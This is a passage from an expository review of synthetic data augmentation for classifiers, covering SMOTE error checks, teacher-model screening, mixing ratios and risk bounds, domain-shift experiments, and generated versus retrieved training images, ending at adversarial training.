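Most studies judge a generator by the classifier trained on its output. Hassanat, Tarawneh and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Oversampling for Class Imbalance Learning*, examined the synthetic points themselves. They hid a random tenth of the common class, ran an oversampling method on the rest, and put the hidden examples back. Then they found the nearest original example to each synthetic point and counted an error if it belonged to the common class. They ran 72 methods on three versions of a dataset about yeast proteins, five times each. Some of the error rates were:

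| Method | Yeast4 | Yeast5 | Yeast6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | 37% | 9% | 23% |
| SMOTE with neighbour editing | 37% | 7% | 22% |
| SMOTE with the iterative filter | 42% | 9% | 23% |
| Borderline-SMOTE (first version) | 22% | 22% | 31% |
| ADASYN | 46% | 17% | 42% |
| KernelADASYN (samples from a density estimate) | 97% | 68% | 100% |
| DSMOTE | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Neither filter made much difference to SMOTE's error rate. A method can also pass the check on one dataset and fail it on another. DSMOTE had the lowest error of all 72 methods on the yeast data, but its error rate was 64% on a fourth dataset, Vehicle3, when a quarter of the common class was hidden.

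Hassanat and colleagues conclude that the generated points most likely belong to the common class and that people should avoid oversampling in practice. Their figures don't support such a strong claim. Only about one method in six had an average error above 50%, and SMOTE's average was 23%. The errors also include points that landed near common-class examples the generator could see. These points probably account for most of the errors, since only a tenth of the common-class examples were hidden.

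The check also lacks a baseline. Yeast4 has 28 common examples for each rare one, so the nearest neighbour of a real rare example will often be common too. To interpret a rate of 37%, an analyst needs the same rate for real rare examples that the generator hasn't seen, which is easy to get by hiding some of the rare class as well. If 35% of those hidden examples also lie nearest to a common one, 37% is no cause for concern.

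Two related papers reached similar conclusions. *Stop oversampling for class imbalance learning* (Tarawneh, Hassanat and colleagues) extended the check to nine datasets. *The Jeopardy of Learning from Over-Sampled Class-Imbalanced Medical Datasets* (Hassanat, Altarawneh and colleagues) found misplaced points in at least one of three medical datasets, with error rates that varied by dataset and method.

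### Scores from a teacher model

Neighbours are less informative for pictures and text, so analysts often use a model's predictions instead. A common screen for generated pictures uses CLIP, a pretrained model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to discard pictures that don't match their prompts.

Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Paint Outside the Box*, score pictures in more detail, for programs that find the part of a picture that a phrase describes. Each real picture comes with a phrase $t$ and a box $B$ around the object. Their generator keeps the inside of the box and repaints everything outside it, so the label stays correct. A teacher model trained on the few real pictures then predicts the box in three versions of each new picture $I$:

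$$S_1 = \text{IoU}\big(T(I, t), B\big), \quad S_2 = 1 - \text{IoU}\big(T(I_{\text{masked}}, t), B\big), \quad P = \text{IoU}\big(T(I, \varnothing), B\big).$$

$T$ is the teacher's prediction, and IoU is the overlap of two boxes divided by the total area they cover. $S_1$ is high if the teacher finds the object easily. $S_2$ is high if the teacher fails once the object is blacked out, which suggests that the new background doesn't reveal the answer. $P$ is high if the teacher finds the object without the phrase. The program standardises the three scores, adds them with chosen weights, and keeps the best of several synthetic pictures for each real one.

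With 1% of the real data, accuracy rose from 28.3% to 33.5%, averaged over four datasets and three random samples. The new pictures, new captions and selection together produced this gain.

Du and colleagues prefer easy pictures because, they argue, a model with very little data has to learn the basic pattern first. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that easy pictures of injuries taught a classifier little. They may both be right at different stages, because a model with almost no training data can learn from easy cases that a better model already gets right.

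The teacher is least reliable in sparse regions, which is where the analyst needs it. A teacher trained on the biased pet pictures would label every synthetic black cat a dog. A screen that keeps only pictures whose labels match the teacher's would then discard all the black cats and keep any correctly labelled black dogs, which aren't needed. A teacher trained on outside data, such as CLIP, probably had black cats in its training set, though it will be weaker on a rare skin disease. Where no such teacher exists, a person has to check a random sample. If a sample of 100 contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%.

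Screening can also change the balance of labels. If it removes 40% of the positive examples in a region and 5% of the negative ones, the odds of a positive label among the remaining examples fall by more than a third. The analyst should count the labels again after the last screen, before deciding how many examples to add.

### How accuracy changes with the number of examples

Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, varied the number of synthetic images per real one (the mixing ratio α) from 0.2 to 8. They used six image datasets and four generators trained without external data: a variational autoencoder, two diffusion models (DDPM and VP-SDE) and flow matching, which learns to move random noise towards images along simple paths. They trained all the classifiers from scratch, using two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-V2) and two transformers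 (ViT and Swin-T).

Accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. The table shows test accuracy with no synthetic pictures and with eight VP-SDE pictures per real one, as averages over three runs:

| Dataset | ConvNeXt-V2 | ViT | Swin-T | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 41.9 → 66.4 | 58.7 → 72.0 | 58.7 → 71.7 | 76.7 → 76.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 82.5 → 91.9 | 85.4 → 92.7 | 87.7 → 93.1 | 94.9 → 94.4 |
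| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.5 → 93.6 | 93.7 → 94.1 | 92.9 → 93.9 | 95.1 → 94.6 |
| MNIST (digits) | 99.2 → 99.0 | 99.0 → 99.2 | 99.2 → 99.0 | 99.6 → 99.1 |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 74.1 → 72.8 | 77.6 → 75.7 | 77.3 → 75.4 | 78.4 → 82.8 |

On the sixth dataset, pictures of blood cells, ConvNeXt-V2 rose from 97.0% to 98.1%.

On the CIFAR data, the weakest classifier gained the most, while ResNet-18, the best one, gained nothing. ResNet-18 was also the best classifier on the skin lesions, but there it was the only one to improve. On the digits, its error rate rose from 0.4% to 0.9%.

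The choice of generator also matters. On CIFAR-100, adding one variational-autoencoder image per real image lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%, while adding images from the diffusion models lowered it by less than one percentage point. The autoencoder's blurry images raised ConvNeXt-V2's accuracy only from 41.9% to 42.5%.

Part of the large gains may come from longer training. Kua and Song fixed the number of passes through the data, so a classifier with α = 8 took nine times as many training steps as one trained only on real pictures. Their fairest comparison is therefore with ordinary transformations, such as shifts, crops and colour changes, which they used to make the same number of extra pictures and trained on for the same number of steps.

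With one extra picture per real one, the transformations beat training on real pictures alone in 15 of 16 combinations of classifier and benchmark dataset (the two CIFAR sets, digits and clothing), and they beat all four generators in nine. The generators did better mainly for the three weaker classifiers on the CIFAR data. For instance, ConvNeXt-V2 on CIFAR-100 reached 51.4% with VP-SDE and 46.6% with transformations. On the skin lesions with α = 8, the transformations improved all four classifiers. Overall, Kua and Song report that the transformations matched most of the largest gains.

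Synthetic pictures were more useful when real ones were scarce. With all 45,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, every generator lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 at α = 1. With only 9,000, every generator raised it. The accuracy with those 9,000 pictures was 84.2%, and adding another 9,000 pictures changed it as follows:

| Added pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| VP-SDE | 86.3% |
| Transformed real pictures | 87.3% |
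| New real pictures | 90.2% |

The new real pictures helped almost three times as much as the synthetic ones.

### What the bound includes

Kua and Song also derive an upper bound on the excess risk, which is how much higher a classifier's error is than that of the best classifier of the same type. It builds on earlier work by Zheng and colleagues (2023). For $n$ real examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

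$$R(\hat f_\alpha) - R(f^\star) \lesssim \frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,M\,d_{TV} + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{(1+\alpha)\,n}} + S + \frac{M\,\mathcal{T}\,\ln n}{1+\alpha}\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \hat R_\alpha,$$

$$S = \beta\left[\frac{\sqrt{\alpha n}}{1+\alpha}\sqrt{\ln\frac1\delta} + \frac{\ln n + \alpha\ln(\alpha n)}{1+\alpha}\ln\frac1\delta\right].$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ means that the bound leaves out constant factors. $M$ is the largest possible loss, which is 1 when the loss simply counts mistakes. The terms are, in order:

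- The mismatch term contains $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance between real and generated data. It grows with α.
- The sample-size term shrinks as the training set grows, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{1+\alpha}$.
- The stability term $S$ depends on $\beta$, the most that the loss on any input can change when one training example changes.
- The dependence term contains $\mathcal{T}$, which measures how much the generator's output changes when one of its real training examples changes. It is zero for a generator that never saw the training set.
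- $\hat R_\alpha$ is the classifier's error on its own training mixture.

A share $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ of the mixture is synthetic, so any classifier's error on the mixture differs from its error on real data by at most that share times $M\,d_{TV}$. The proof applies this bound to both the trained classifier and the best possible one, which gives the weight $2\alpha/(1+\alpha)$.

With 6,000 real pictures, $M = 1$ and $\ln(1/\delta) = 3$ (about 95% confidence), the sample-size term is $\sqrt{3/6000} = 0.0224$ without synthetic data. With α = 1 it falls to $\sqrt{3/12000} = 0.0158$, a reduction of about 0.0065. The mismatch term has weight 1 at this ratio, so any total variation distance above 0.0065 outweighs the reduction, if the other terms and the constants are ignored. A larger α raises this limit only slightly, to 0.0084 at α = 8, and no ratio raises it above 0.0112.

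Real generators are much farther away than that. Kua and Song estimated a lower limit for $d_{TV}$ by comparing each of 36 classifiers' error on real test pictures with its error on generated ones. Apart from sampling error, the gap can't exceed $d_{TV}$, so they used the largest gap as the limit. For VP-SDE, the limit was 0.03 on CIFAR-10, 0.08 on CIFAR-100 and 0.23 on the skin lesions. For the variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10, it was 0.77.

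But this arithmetic compares two upper bounds and doesn't predict accuracy. Knowing that one model errs on at most 50% of inputs and another on at most 60% doesn't show which of them errs less. The skin-lesion data have 6,306 training pictures and a distance of at least 0.23, so by the simplified calculation, adding synthetic pictures should be a bad idea. Yet they raised ResNet-18's score by more than four points. Total variation distance also counts differences that don't matter for training. If a generator always gave one corner pixel a value that never occurs in real pictures, the distance would be 1, but the pictures could still be excellent training examples.

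The bound is more useful for showing the direction of each effect. On five of the six datasets, generators with a larger measured gap tended to help less. The theory also implies that the gain can't exceed the excess risk of the classifier trained on real data alone. ResNet-18 misclassifies 0.42% of the digits, so no synthetic data could improve it by more than 0.42 percentage points.

The gap between a classifier's error rates on real and synthetic examples is a quick way to screen a whole synthetic batch. If the classifier errs on 20% of held-out real examples and 3% of synthetic ones, the two distributions differ by about 0.17 or more, and the synthetic examples are probably too easy. A small gap is weaker evidence that the distributions match, since the gap might be larger with a different classifier.

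### Is there a best share?

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, treat synthetic data as a form of regularisation. Their model minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{synthetic}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the total weight that the synthetic data get. If every example counts equally, $\lambda = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$. A small share leaves the model sensitive to accidents in the real sample, and a large one makes it copy the generator's errors. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped error curve with a best share in between.

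For kernel regression, a method that fits smooth curves, they derive a formula for the best mixing ratio. Its exponent is close to 1/4, so that approximately

$$\alpha^\star \propto \left(\frac{1 + \sigma^2/D}{n}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the real labels and $D$ measures how far the generator is from the truth. Noisier labels and a better generator both favour more synthetic data. With 16 times as many real examples, the best ratio falls by half, although the best *number* of synthetic examples still rises eightfold.

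Taken literally, the formula always implies adding some synthetic data, however bad the generator is, because the model has no other regularisation, such as a penalty on large coefficients.

Shidani and colleagues tested the prediction on brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. They trained a network to outline lesions using 100 real scans and between 0.25 and 8 times as much synthetic data. As they added synthetic data, the validation error fell and then rose, whereas adding more real data kept lowering it. Noisier synthetic scans made the U-shape sharper.

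They also studied a shift between two sources of scans. Under shift, their bound on the error includes a term proportional to

$$\lambda\,W(P_T, G) + (1-\lambda)\,W(P_T, P),$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one would have to move the examples of one distribution to turn it into the other. $P_T$ is the target distribution, $G$ the generator's and $P$ that of the real training data. If the generator is closer to the target than the real data are, this favours a larger synthetic share. In the experiment, clean synthetic scans in the style of the target source helped considerably. With very noisy ones, it could be better to add more real scans from the wrong source.

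However, they had trained the generator on a large collection of real scans from the target source. Someone with a truly sparse region has no such collection, and a generator trained on the data they do have will usually produce examples no closer to the target than that data.

Shidani and colleagues suggest using one to two synthetic examples per real one in practice. They also calculated a best ratio of 1.96 for their images, close to the observed value of about 2, but the same calculation gave 0.12 after the data were rescaled to unit variance. The calculation is therefore not a safe guide, because its result depends so strongly on how the data are scaled.

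Kua and Song's results don't support a universal ratio either. On CIFAR-100, three of the four classifiers were still improving at α = 8 with the diffusion models. With DDPM images, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.9% at α = 1 and then rose to 77.1% at α = 8, so it dipped in the middle instead of peaking there.

### Giving synthetic examples less weight

The number of synthetic examples and their total influence don't have to go together. If each synthetic example has weight $w$ in the training loss and each real one has weight 1, the synthetic share is

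$$\lambda = \frac{w\alpha}{1 + w\alpha}.$$

Four synthetic examples per real one with a weight of ¼ have the same total influence as one with full weight. The larger set is less affected by luck in what the generator happened to produce. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{(1+w\alpha)^2}{1+w^2\alpha}.$$

With 1,000 real examples, this gives 3,200 for the four light examples and 2,000 for the single heavy one. The formula covers only random variation, and adding examples doesn't correct errors the generator makes consistently.

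Examples that barely passed a screen can also be given less weight than the others. Kua and Song cite a 2025 study that improved image classifiers by reweighting samples from a diffusion model, although it also changed how the generator was trained.

Low weights give little protection against a single distant point. In the earlier straight-line example, adding the point (5, 1) cut the slope from 1 to 0.14. With a tenth of the weight, the point still cuts the slope to 0.37. Down-weighting helps with a large batch of slightly wrong examples, but an analyst should remove an extreme outlier or use a model that can accommodate it.

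### When to stop adding

Neither the bound nor the formula for the best share gives a usable number, so the analyst has to find one by testing on real data. This requires two sets of real target examples, one for choosing α and the other, reserved from the start, for the final comparison. A workable rule is:

1. Train on the real data with ordinary transformations or class weights, whichever suits the data, and record the score on the first set.
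2. Add synthetic examples at α = 0.25, then keep doubling. Use the same number of training steps each time, and repeat each setting with several random seeds.
3. Record the score for the sparse region separately from the score for everything else.
4. Stop when two doublings in a row bring no gain in the sparse region larger than the standard error, or when the loss elsewhere exceeds a limit set in advance.
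5. Choose the smallest α whose score is within one standard error of the best, and test it once on the reserved set.

The final test matters because the best of several settings looks better than it is. Suppose the analyst tries five values of α that are all as good as the baseline, and measures each gain with a standard error of 1.8 points. The highest of the five will show a gain of about 1.5 to 2 points by chance alone. If the chosen setting doesn't beat the baseline on the reserved examples, the analyst should add no synthetic examples.

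## What tests on shifted data have found

In most of the experiments described so far, the test data resembled the training data, so the results can't show whether synthetic examples help when a classifier moves to another hospital or has to recognise drawings after learning from photographs. Researchers call this problem domain generalisation when the model gets no examples from the target distribution during training. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) lists synthetic data as one way to widen the range of training inputs, so that an unseen target is more likely to fall within it.

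Interpreting such a test requires knowing what data the generator was trained on. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods that label every pixel of a picture, argues that many of these methods gain a significant advantage, and sidestep the actual problem, by using extra real pictures. A pretrained image generator has the same advantage, because its training data probably include pictures of the target kind. This is useful to an analyst who only wants a working classifier, but a gain from such a generator isn't evidence that a generator fitted to the training set alone would achieve the same.

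### Generators that had seen no target data

Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2023), in *DiffAug*, used a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet to alter ImageNet pictures. They added a random amount of noise to a training picture and then removed all the predicted noise in a single step, which gives the estimate $\hat x_0$ that Um and colleagues used to measure rarity. The altered picture keeps the original's label. It looks much like the original if little noise was added, but a lot of noise leaves a blur that may resemble something else, and some versions of a dog looked like buildings.

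The test set, ImageNet-C, consists of ordinary ImageNet test pictures with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and compression. At the highest severity, accuracy changed as follows:

| Classifier and other augmentation | Without DiffAug | With DiffAug |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.9% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 26.7% | 29.5% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 31.9% | 33.8% |
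| ResNet-50 with both | 39.5% | 41.2% |
| Vision transformer | 50.8% | 52.8% |

Accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 0.2 points. The gain of two or three points appears in every row, so DiffAug seems to add something that the other methods lack. The gain is still much smaller than that from AugMix, which needs no generator. DiffAug improved accuracy only slightly on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

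The wrong labels did surprisingly little damage here. Sastry and colleagues explain that a DiffAug picture tends to lose its class only when it is also visibly degraded, so the classifier can learn to be less confident about degraded pictures. They deliberately don't clean the pictures up any further, because a sharp picture of a building labeled "dog" would have no visible degradation for the classifier to associate with lower confidence.

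They also tried denoising the test pictures, averaging the predictions for each picture and nine denoised versions of it. This raised the plain ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted pictures from 17.9% to 27.1%, a bigger gain than training on denoised pictures had given, but lowered its accuracy on clean pictures by almost five points. With DiffAug training as well, accuracy was 32.2% on corrupted pictures, and the loss on clean ones was only about one point.

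DiffAug alters existing pictures. Sastry and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no advantage in using entirely new pictures from a generator trained only on ImageNet.

A set of medical experiments was more favourable. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained diffusion models on three kinds of medical image and added the generated images to the training data of a diagnostic model. When they wanted to correct an imbalance in an attribute $a$, such as sex or hospital, they drew synthetic examples from

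$$Q(x, y, a) = P(y)\,U(a)\,G(x \mid y, a),$$

where $P(y)$ is the share of each diagnosis in the training data, $U(a)$ gives every value of the attribute the same probability, and $G$ is the generator. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 training images show women. Adding 10,000 generated images, half of them of women, raises the share of women from 1% to 25.5%. The formula also makes diagnosis and attribute independent in the synthetic data. That removes accidental links between them, but it also weakens true ones, such as a disease that really is more common in men.

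For chest X-rays, both models trained on 201,055 images from the CheXpert collection, and the shifted test used 17,723 images from another collection, ChestX-ray14. The generator was not trained on any ChestX-ray14 images. Averaged over five conditions, ROC-AUC on ChestX-ray14 rose by a relative 5.2%, and the gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%. The improvement was larger than on held-out CheXpert images. All the methods compared trained for the same number of steps, so longer training doesn't explain the improvement.

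This result seems to conflict with the argument of Kulynych and colleagues that a generator without outside information cannot systematically correct a shift. It doesn't refute them, since such a generator could still correct some shifts by chance. The generator also had a little more information than the diagnostic model, because it learned from X-rays with uncertain diagnoses that the diagnostic model didn't use. Ktena and colleagues describe generation as a form of regularisation. Regularisation can help a model on another collection by making it rely less on quirks of the first, but this isn't guaranteed.

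In the breast cancer experiment, the measured benefit of generated images depended heavily on the baseline. The model had to find cancer cells in images of lymph nodes from five hospitals, which stain their samples differently. The generator learned from three hospitals' images, including 1.8 million unlabelled ones, and the final test used images from one of the other two. The best method combined generated images with random colour changes. It raised accuracy by 48.5% relative to a model trained with neither, but by only 3.2% relative to a model trained with colour changes alone. By these figures, colour changes alone would have raised accuracy by about 44%, so someone who knew that hospitals use different stains could have gained nearly all of the benefit without a generator.

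### A generator that had seen unlabelled target images

In their work on skin diseases, Ktena and colleagues used labelled training images from patients in Hawaii and California, and tested on two shifted datasets from Australia and Colombia. They also trained the generator on images from Australia and Colombia, without the diagnoses.

Under covariate shift this is exactly the missing information, because

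$$P_T(x, y) = P_T(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

The unlabelled images show which inputs occur in the target, and the labelled ones show how inputs relate to diagnoses. Abdel-Azim and colleagues say such "domain transfer" aims to draw synthetic data from something close to the target distribution. The skin data only partly fit the formula, because disease frequencies also differed between countries.

In the hardest version, the experimenters kept at most 100 training images of the under-represented sex. They measured the share of high-risk cases, such as melanoma, that the model caught. Adding synthetic images generated for a given diagnosis and sex raised that share by a relative 27.3% on American test images and 63.5% on Australian ones. It also made the gap between the sexes on the Australian images 7.5 times smaller. Standard random image transformations helped on the American images but not on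 the Australian ones.

These are the largest medical gains, but a relative gain is hard to interpret without its starting point. An increase of 63.5% could be from 20% to 33% or from 50% to 82%. The sex that was rare in training was also common in the Australian test set, which favours any method that corrects that imbalance. None of the competing methods used the unlabelled Australian images, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the generator and how much from those images. Robust self-training, described earlier, is one way to use unlabelled images without generating new ones.

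### Pretrained generators with a description of the gap

An analyst without target images may still be able to describe what the training data lack. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) tests this with DomainNet, a collection of pictures of 345 kinds of object in six styles. The training set had 20 photographs per class. Several methods based on the image generator Stable Diffusion made five new pictures for each photograph, using prompts that named the style, such as "a clipart image of a" followed by the class. Diff-Mix, the best method overall, starts from real pictures and puts objects of one class into scenes from another.

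| Test pictures | Photographs only | With Diff-Mix | As a share of accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 24.5% | 49.7% | – |
| Clip art | 6.4% | 31.6% | 26% → 64% |
| Paintings | 6.0% | 24.7% | 25% → 50% |
| Sketches | 2.3% | 24.9% | 9% → 50% |
| Infographics | 1.6% | 11.0% | 6% → 22% |
| Quick line drawings | 0.8% | 5.0% | 3% → 10% |

The last column matters because a better classifier usually improves on every test, and with only 20 photographs per class, more pictures of almost any kind would probably help. Accuracy on clip art rose almost fivefold while accuracy on photographs about doubled, so the generated pictures narrowed the gap between styles as well as improving the classifier overall.

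The quick line drawings, which are crude doodles, gained the least in percentage points. The study suggests that Stable Diffusion could already produce clip art, paintings and sketches well, but nothing close to these drawings. One would expect this pattern if the outside information came from the generator's training data.

The comparison has two weaknesses. It does not include ordinary augmentation on DomainNet, although in a similar test on another dataset, mixup added only about two points while Diff-Mix added 26. The classifiers trained on generated pictures may also have trained for longer. On that other dataset, training with generated pictures took almost four times as much computing time as training without them, so some of the improvement may come from extra training steps, as in Kua and Song's experiments with mixing ratios.

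Written prompts also require someone to describe the target. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that some visual styles are too abstract to describe and that nobody can list every possible style. Its method instead learns the prompts, using one set to hold the category fixed and another to vary the style.

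### Rare combinations and worst-group accuracy

Sometimes the missing inputs are new combinations of familiar things, like the black cats in the pet data. In *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026) used NICO, a dataset with 60 kinds of object in 6 kinds of setting. Some of the 360 combinations are much rarer than others. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the combination where it does worst.

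A plain prompt such as "a photo of [object] in [setting]" often produces pictures that look quite unlike those in the dataset. To avoid this, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on each training picture, so that it learned one new "word" for the object as it appears in that picture and another for the background. They then kept the object's word and replaced the background's with the name of another setting. They generated 229,000 pictures this way, about 640 per combination on average, which gave all combinations the same number of examples.

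| Method | Generated pictures | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0 | 85.3% | 35.0% |
| CRT, the best method without generation | 0 | 85.2% | 43.3% |
| Plain text prompts | 229,000 | 85.2% | 33.5% |
| Feedback guidance | 229,000 | 85.3% | 49.2% |
| Personalised generator | 229,000 | 85.8% | 49.2% |

Plain prompts give the same number of pictures and the same perfect balance as the methods in the two rows below, but worst-group accuracy is no better than with no generated pictures. So adding pictures to the right groups isn't enough to improve it.

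The two successful methods address different faults. The personalised generator keeps the pictures close to the look of the dataset. Feedback guidance, an earlier method, uses the same plain prompts but steers the generator with the uncertainty of a standard classifier, which should produce harder pictures. They tie on the worst group, and the personalised generator is half a point better overall. CRT, a method for imbalanced data, achieved more than half of the gain over standard training without generating any pictures, reaching 43.3%.

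Liang and colleagues also tried their method on crowded scenes from the COCO dataset, in which skis, for example, nearly always appear with a person. Erasing the person leaves the skis floating in the air, so their generator redraws the scene. A second model checks each picture and discards those that still contain a person. Liang and colleagues report a 5.4% improvement over standard training on COCO.

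Unusual settings were also the subject of Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*. They had Stable Diffusion draw everyday objects in hundreds of backgrounds, textures and materials, for example a bench in a swimming pool. The pictures that several existing models got wrong became a new test set, also called ImageNet-D, and the pictures that those models got right served as extra training data. They then fine-tuned a small classifier, ResNet-18, and tested it on ImageNet-D and on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of objects against varied backgrounds:

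| Extra training data | ImageNet | ObjectNet (real photographs) | ImageNet-D (generated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| More ImageNet photographs | 59.8% | 24.8% | 10.4% |
| Generated pictures | 56.6% | 26.1% | 27.9% |

On ObjectNet, the generated pictures beat extra real photographs by 1.3 points, which is rare in this literature. However, the real photographs came from ImageNet, so they probably added few unusual settings. The gain on ImageNet-D was four times the gain on ObjectNet, probably because the same generator made both the training pictures and the test. An analyst who judged the method by a generated test set would have greatly overestimated its value for real photographs.

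The same study shows that robustness to one kind of shift doesn't imply robustness to another. AugMix clearly reduced errors on ImageNet-C's corrupted images, but on ImageNet-D it lowered accuracy from 10.2% to 8.8%.

### Generated pictures in place of real ones

The clearest evidence of harm comes from an experiment by Hataya, Bao and Arai in *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?* (2022). They worried that generated pictures on the web would end up in future training sets, so they replaced 20%, 40% or 80% of the ImageNet training pictures with Stable Diffusion pictures, made with prompts like "A photo of African elephant". As a control, they replaced the same shares with real pictures from WebVision, which was collected by searching the web for the same class names. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on the ordinary test and on two shifted ones. ImageNet-A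 consists of real photographs that an earlier ResNet-50 got wrong, so this kind of model always scores low on it.

| Training pictures | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from ImageNet | 75.7% | 36.7% | 1.8% |
| 20% generated | 74.5% | 35.7% | 2.1% |
| 40% generated | 72.6% | 35.0% | 1.7% |
| 80% generated | 65.3% | 30.0% | 1.6% |
| 20% from the web | 75.1% | 40.7% | 3.6% |
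| 40% from the web | 73.9% | 41.5% | 3.8% |
| 80% from the web | 68.3% | 40.0% | 5.0% |

Accuracy on ImageNet-R fell steadily as the share of generated pictures rose. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose slightly at a 20% share, but the gain was only about 27 of 7,500 pictures and had vanished at 40%, so it is weak evidence of a benefit. The web pictures also lowered ordinary accuracy, but they raised accuracy on both shifted tests at every share.

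Hataya and colleagues attribute the difference to a lack of variety in the generated pictures. By one measure, real training pictures covered 79% of the range of the test pictures, and generated ones only 34%. Longer and more varied prompts raised the second figure to 45%. Some labels were also wrong. In ImageNet, "titi" means a monkey, but the word also names people, plants and places, and the generator produced pictures of those too.

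The experiment shows that generated pictures are worse than the real ones they replaced, but not that adding them does harm, which is what matters when filling a gap. Hataya and colleagues report the effect of adding them only on the ordinary test. Adding generated pictures to the full dataset left accuracy at 75.7% or lowered it slightly, to about 75%. With only 5% of the real pictures, filling up the dataset with generated ones raised accuracy from 44.7% to 52.1%, while web pictures raised it to 61.4%.

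### What later generators changed

Newer generators have not fixed this problem. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025. For each one, they trained a ResNet-50 on 100,000 generated pictures of 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on real photographs. With class names as prompts, accuracy declined as the generators got newer. Object detection followed the same trend. Average precision was 11.9 with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and 3.1 with pictures from Qwen-Image (2025), compared with 20.2 with real pictures.

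The newer generators follow prompts more faithfully and make more attractive pictures, but the pictures of each class are more alike. Classifiers trained on real photographs recognise them easily, but training on them produces classifiers that do badly on real photographs. The easily recognised pictures of injuries in the earlier study of data-scarce domains had the same fault. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that detailed captions helped a lot, although fine textures stayed poor. They wrote those captions by describing real training photographs, which an empty region doesn't have.

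The loss also appears when generated pictures only supplement real ones. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* includes a test on bird species with five photographs per species. Accuracy was 52.2% without generated pictures. With Diff-Mix, it was 63.0% using Stable Diffusion 1.5, 51.1% using version 2.1 and 46.1% using version 3.5. Version 3.5 made the sharpest pictures but lost details such as the colour of the head feathers. For broad classes, where such details matter less, the three versions did about equally well.

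Neither comparison of old and new generators used a shifted test such as ImageNet-R, so the effect of a 2025 generator on Hataya and colleagues' mixtures is unknown. Careful selection may recover some of the lost variety. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) reports that selecting informative and diverse images from a generated pool consistently improved accuracy on shifted versions of several datasets, including corrupted images and those from other search engines.

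### Retrieving real pictures instead

A pretrained image generator learned from real pictures, and an analyst can sometimes use those pictures instead. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared the two options in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, which learned from LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion captioned web pictures. For each of five recognition tasks, they both generated pictures of the classes and searched LAION-2B for them, by looking for the class name in the captions or by comparing embeddings. They then used each set in the same way to fine-tune a CLIP model that had already trained on LAION-2B.

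The retrieved pictures matched or outperformed the generated ones on every task. The largest difference was in recognising types of aircraft, where accuracy was 64.9% without fine-tuning, 68.7% with 139,000 generated pictures and 82.7% with 139,000 retrieved ones. Matching the result from 15,000 retrieved pictures required 500,000 generated ones. Adding generated pictures to the full retrieved set made the result worse.

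To find out why, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved pictures and used Stable Diffusion to redraw them. Any amount of redrawing lowered accuracy on aircraft, so the generator's small flaws do harm training. But moderately redrawn pictures still gave higher accuracy than fully generated ones, because they kept the right content. For example, an Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the fully generated pictures often showed the wrong number of engines.

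These results all come from standard test sets, and Geng and colleagues leave robustness to future work. The nearest evidence on shifted data is the WebVision control, where real web pictures raised accuracy on ImageNet-R and generated ones lowered it. The real pictures came from the same kind of source as the generator's training data, though not from that data itself.

Retrieval works only if the collection is open and contains the missing examples, and many companies don't publish their training data. A web collection is also a poor source for some specialised fields. Geng and colleagues cite a study in which images from a generator adapted with real medical images were better training data than medical images retrieved from LAION. They suggest that generation may be most useful for combinations that are rare or absent in the collection. The bench in the swimming pool is probably one such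 combination.

### Adversarial perturbations

Some shifts are deliberate, like the tiny alterations that Raghunathan and colleagues used to fool an image classifier. Researchers call these adversarial perturbations. Adversarial training prepares a model for them by minimising the worst loss within a small distance $\epsilon$ of each training picture:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big],$$

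where $\delta$ is the perturbation and no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model still gets right under attack. This kind of training needs far more data than ordinary training, which is why extra pictures help.

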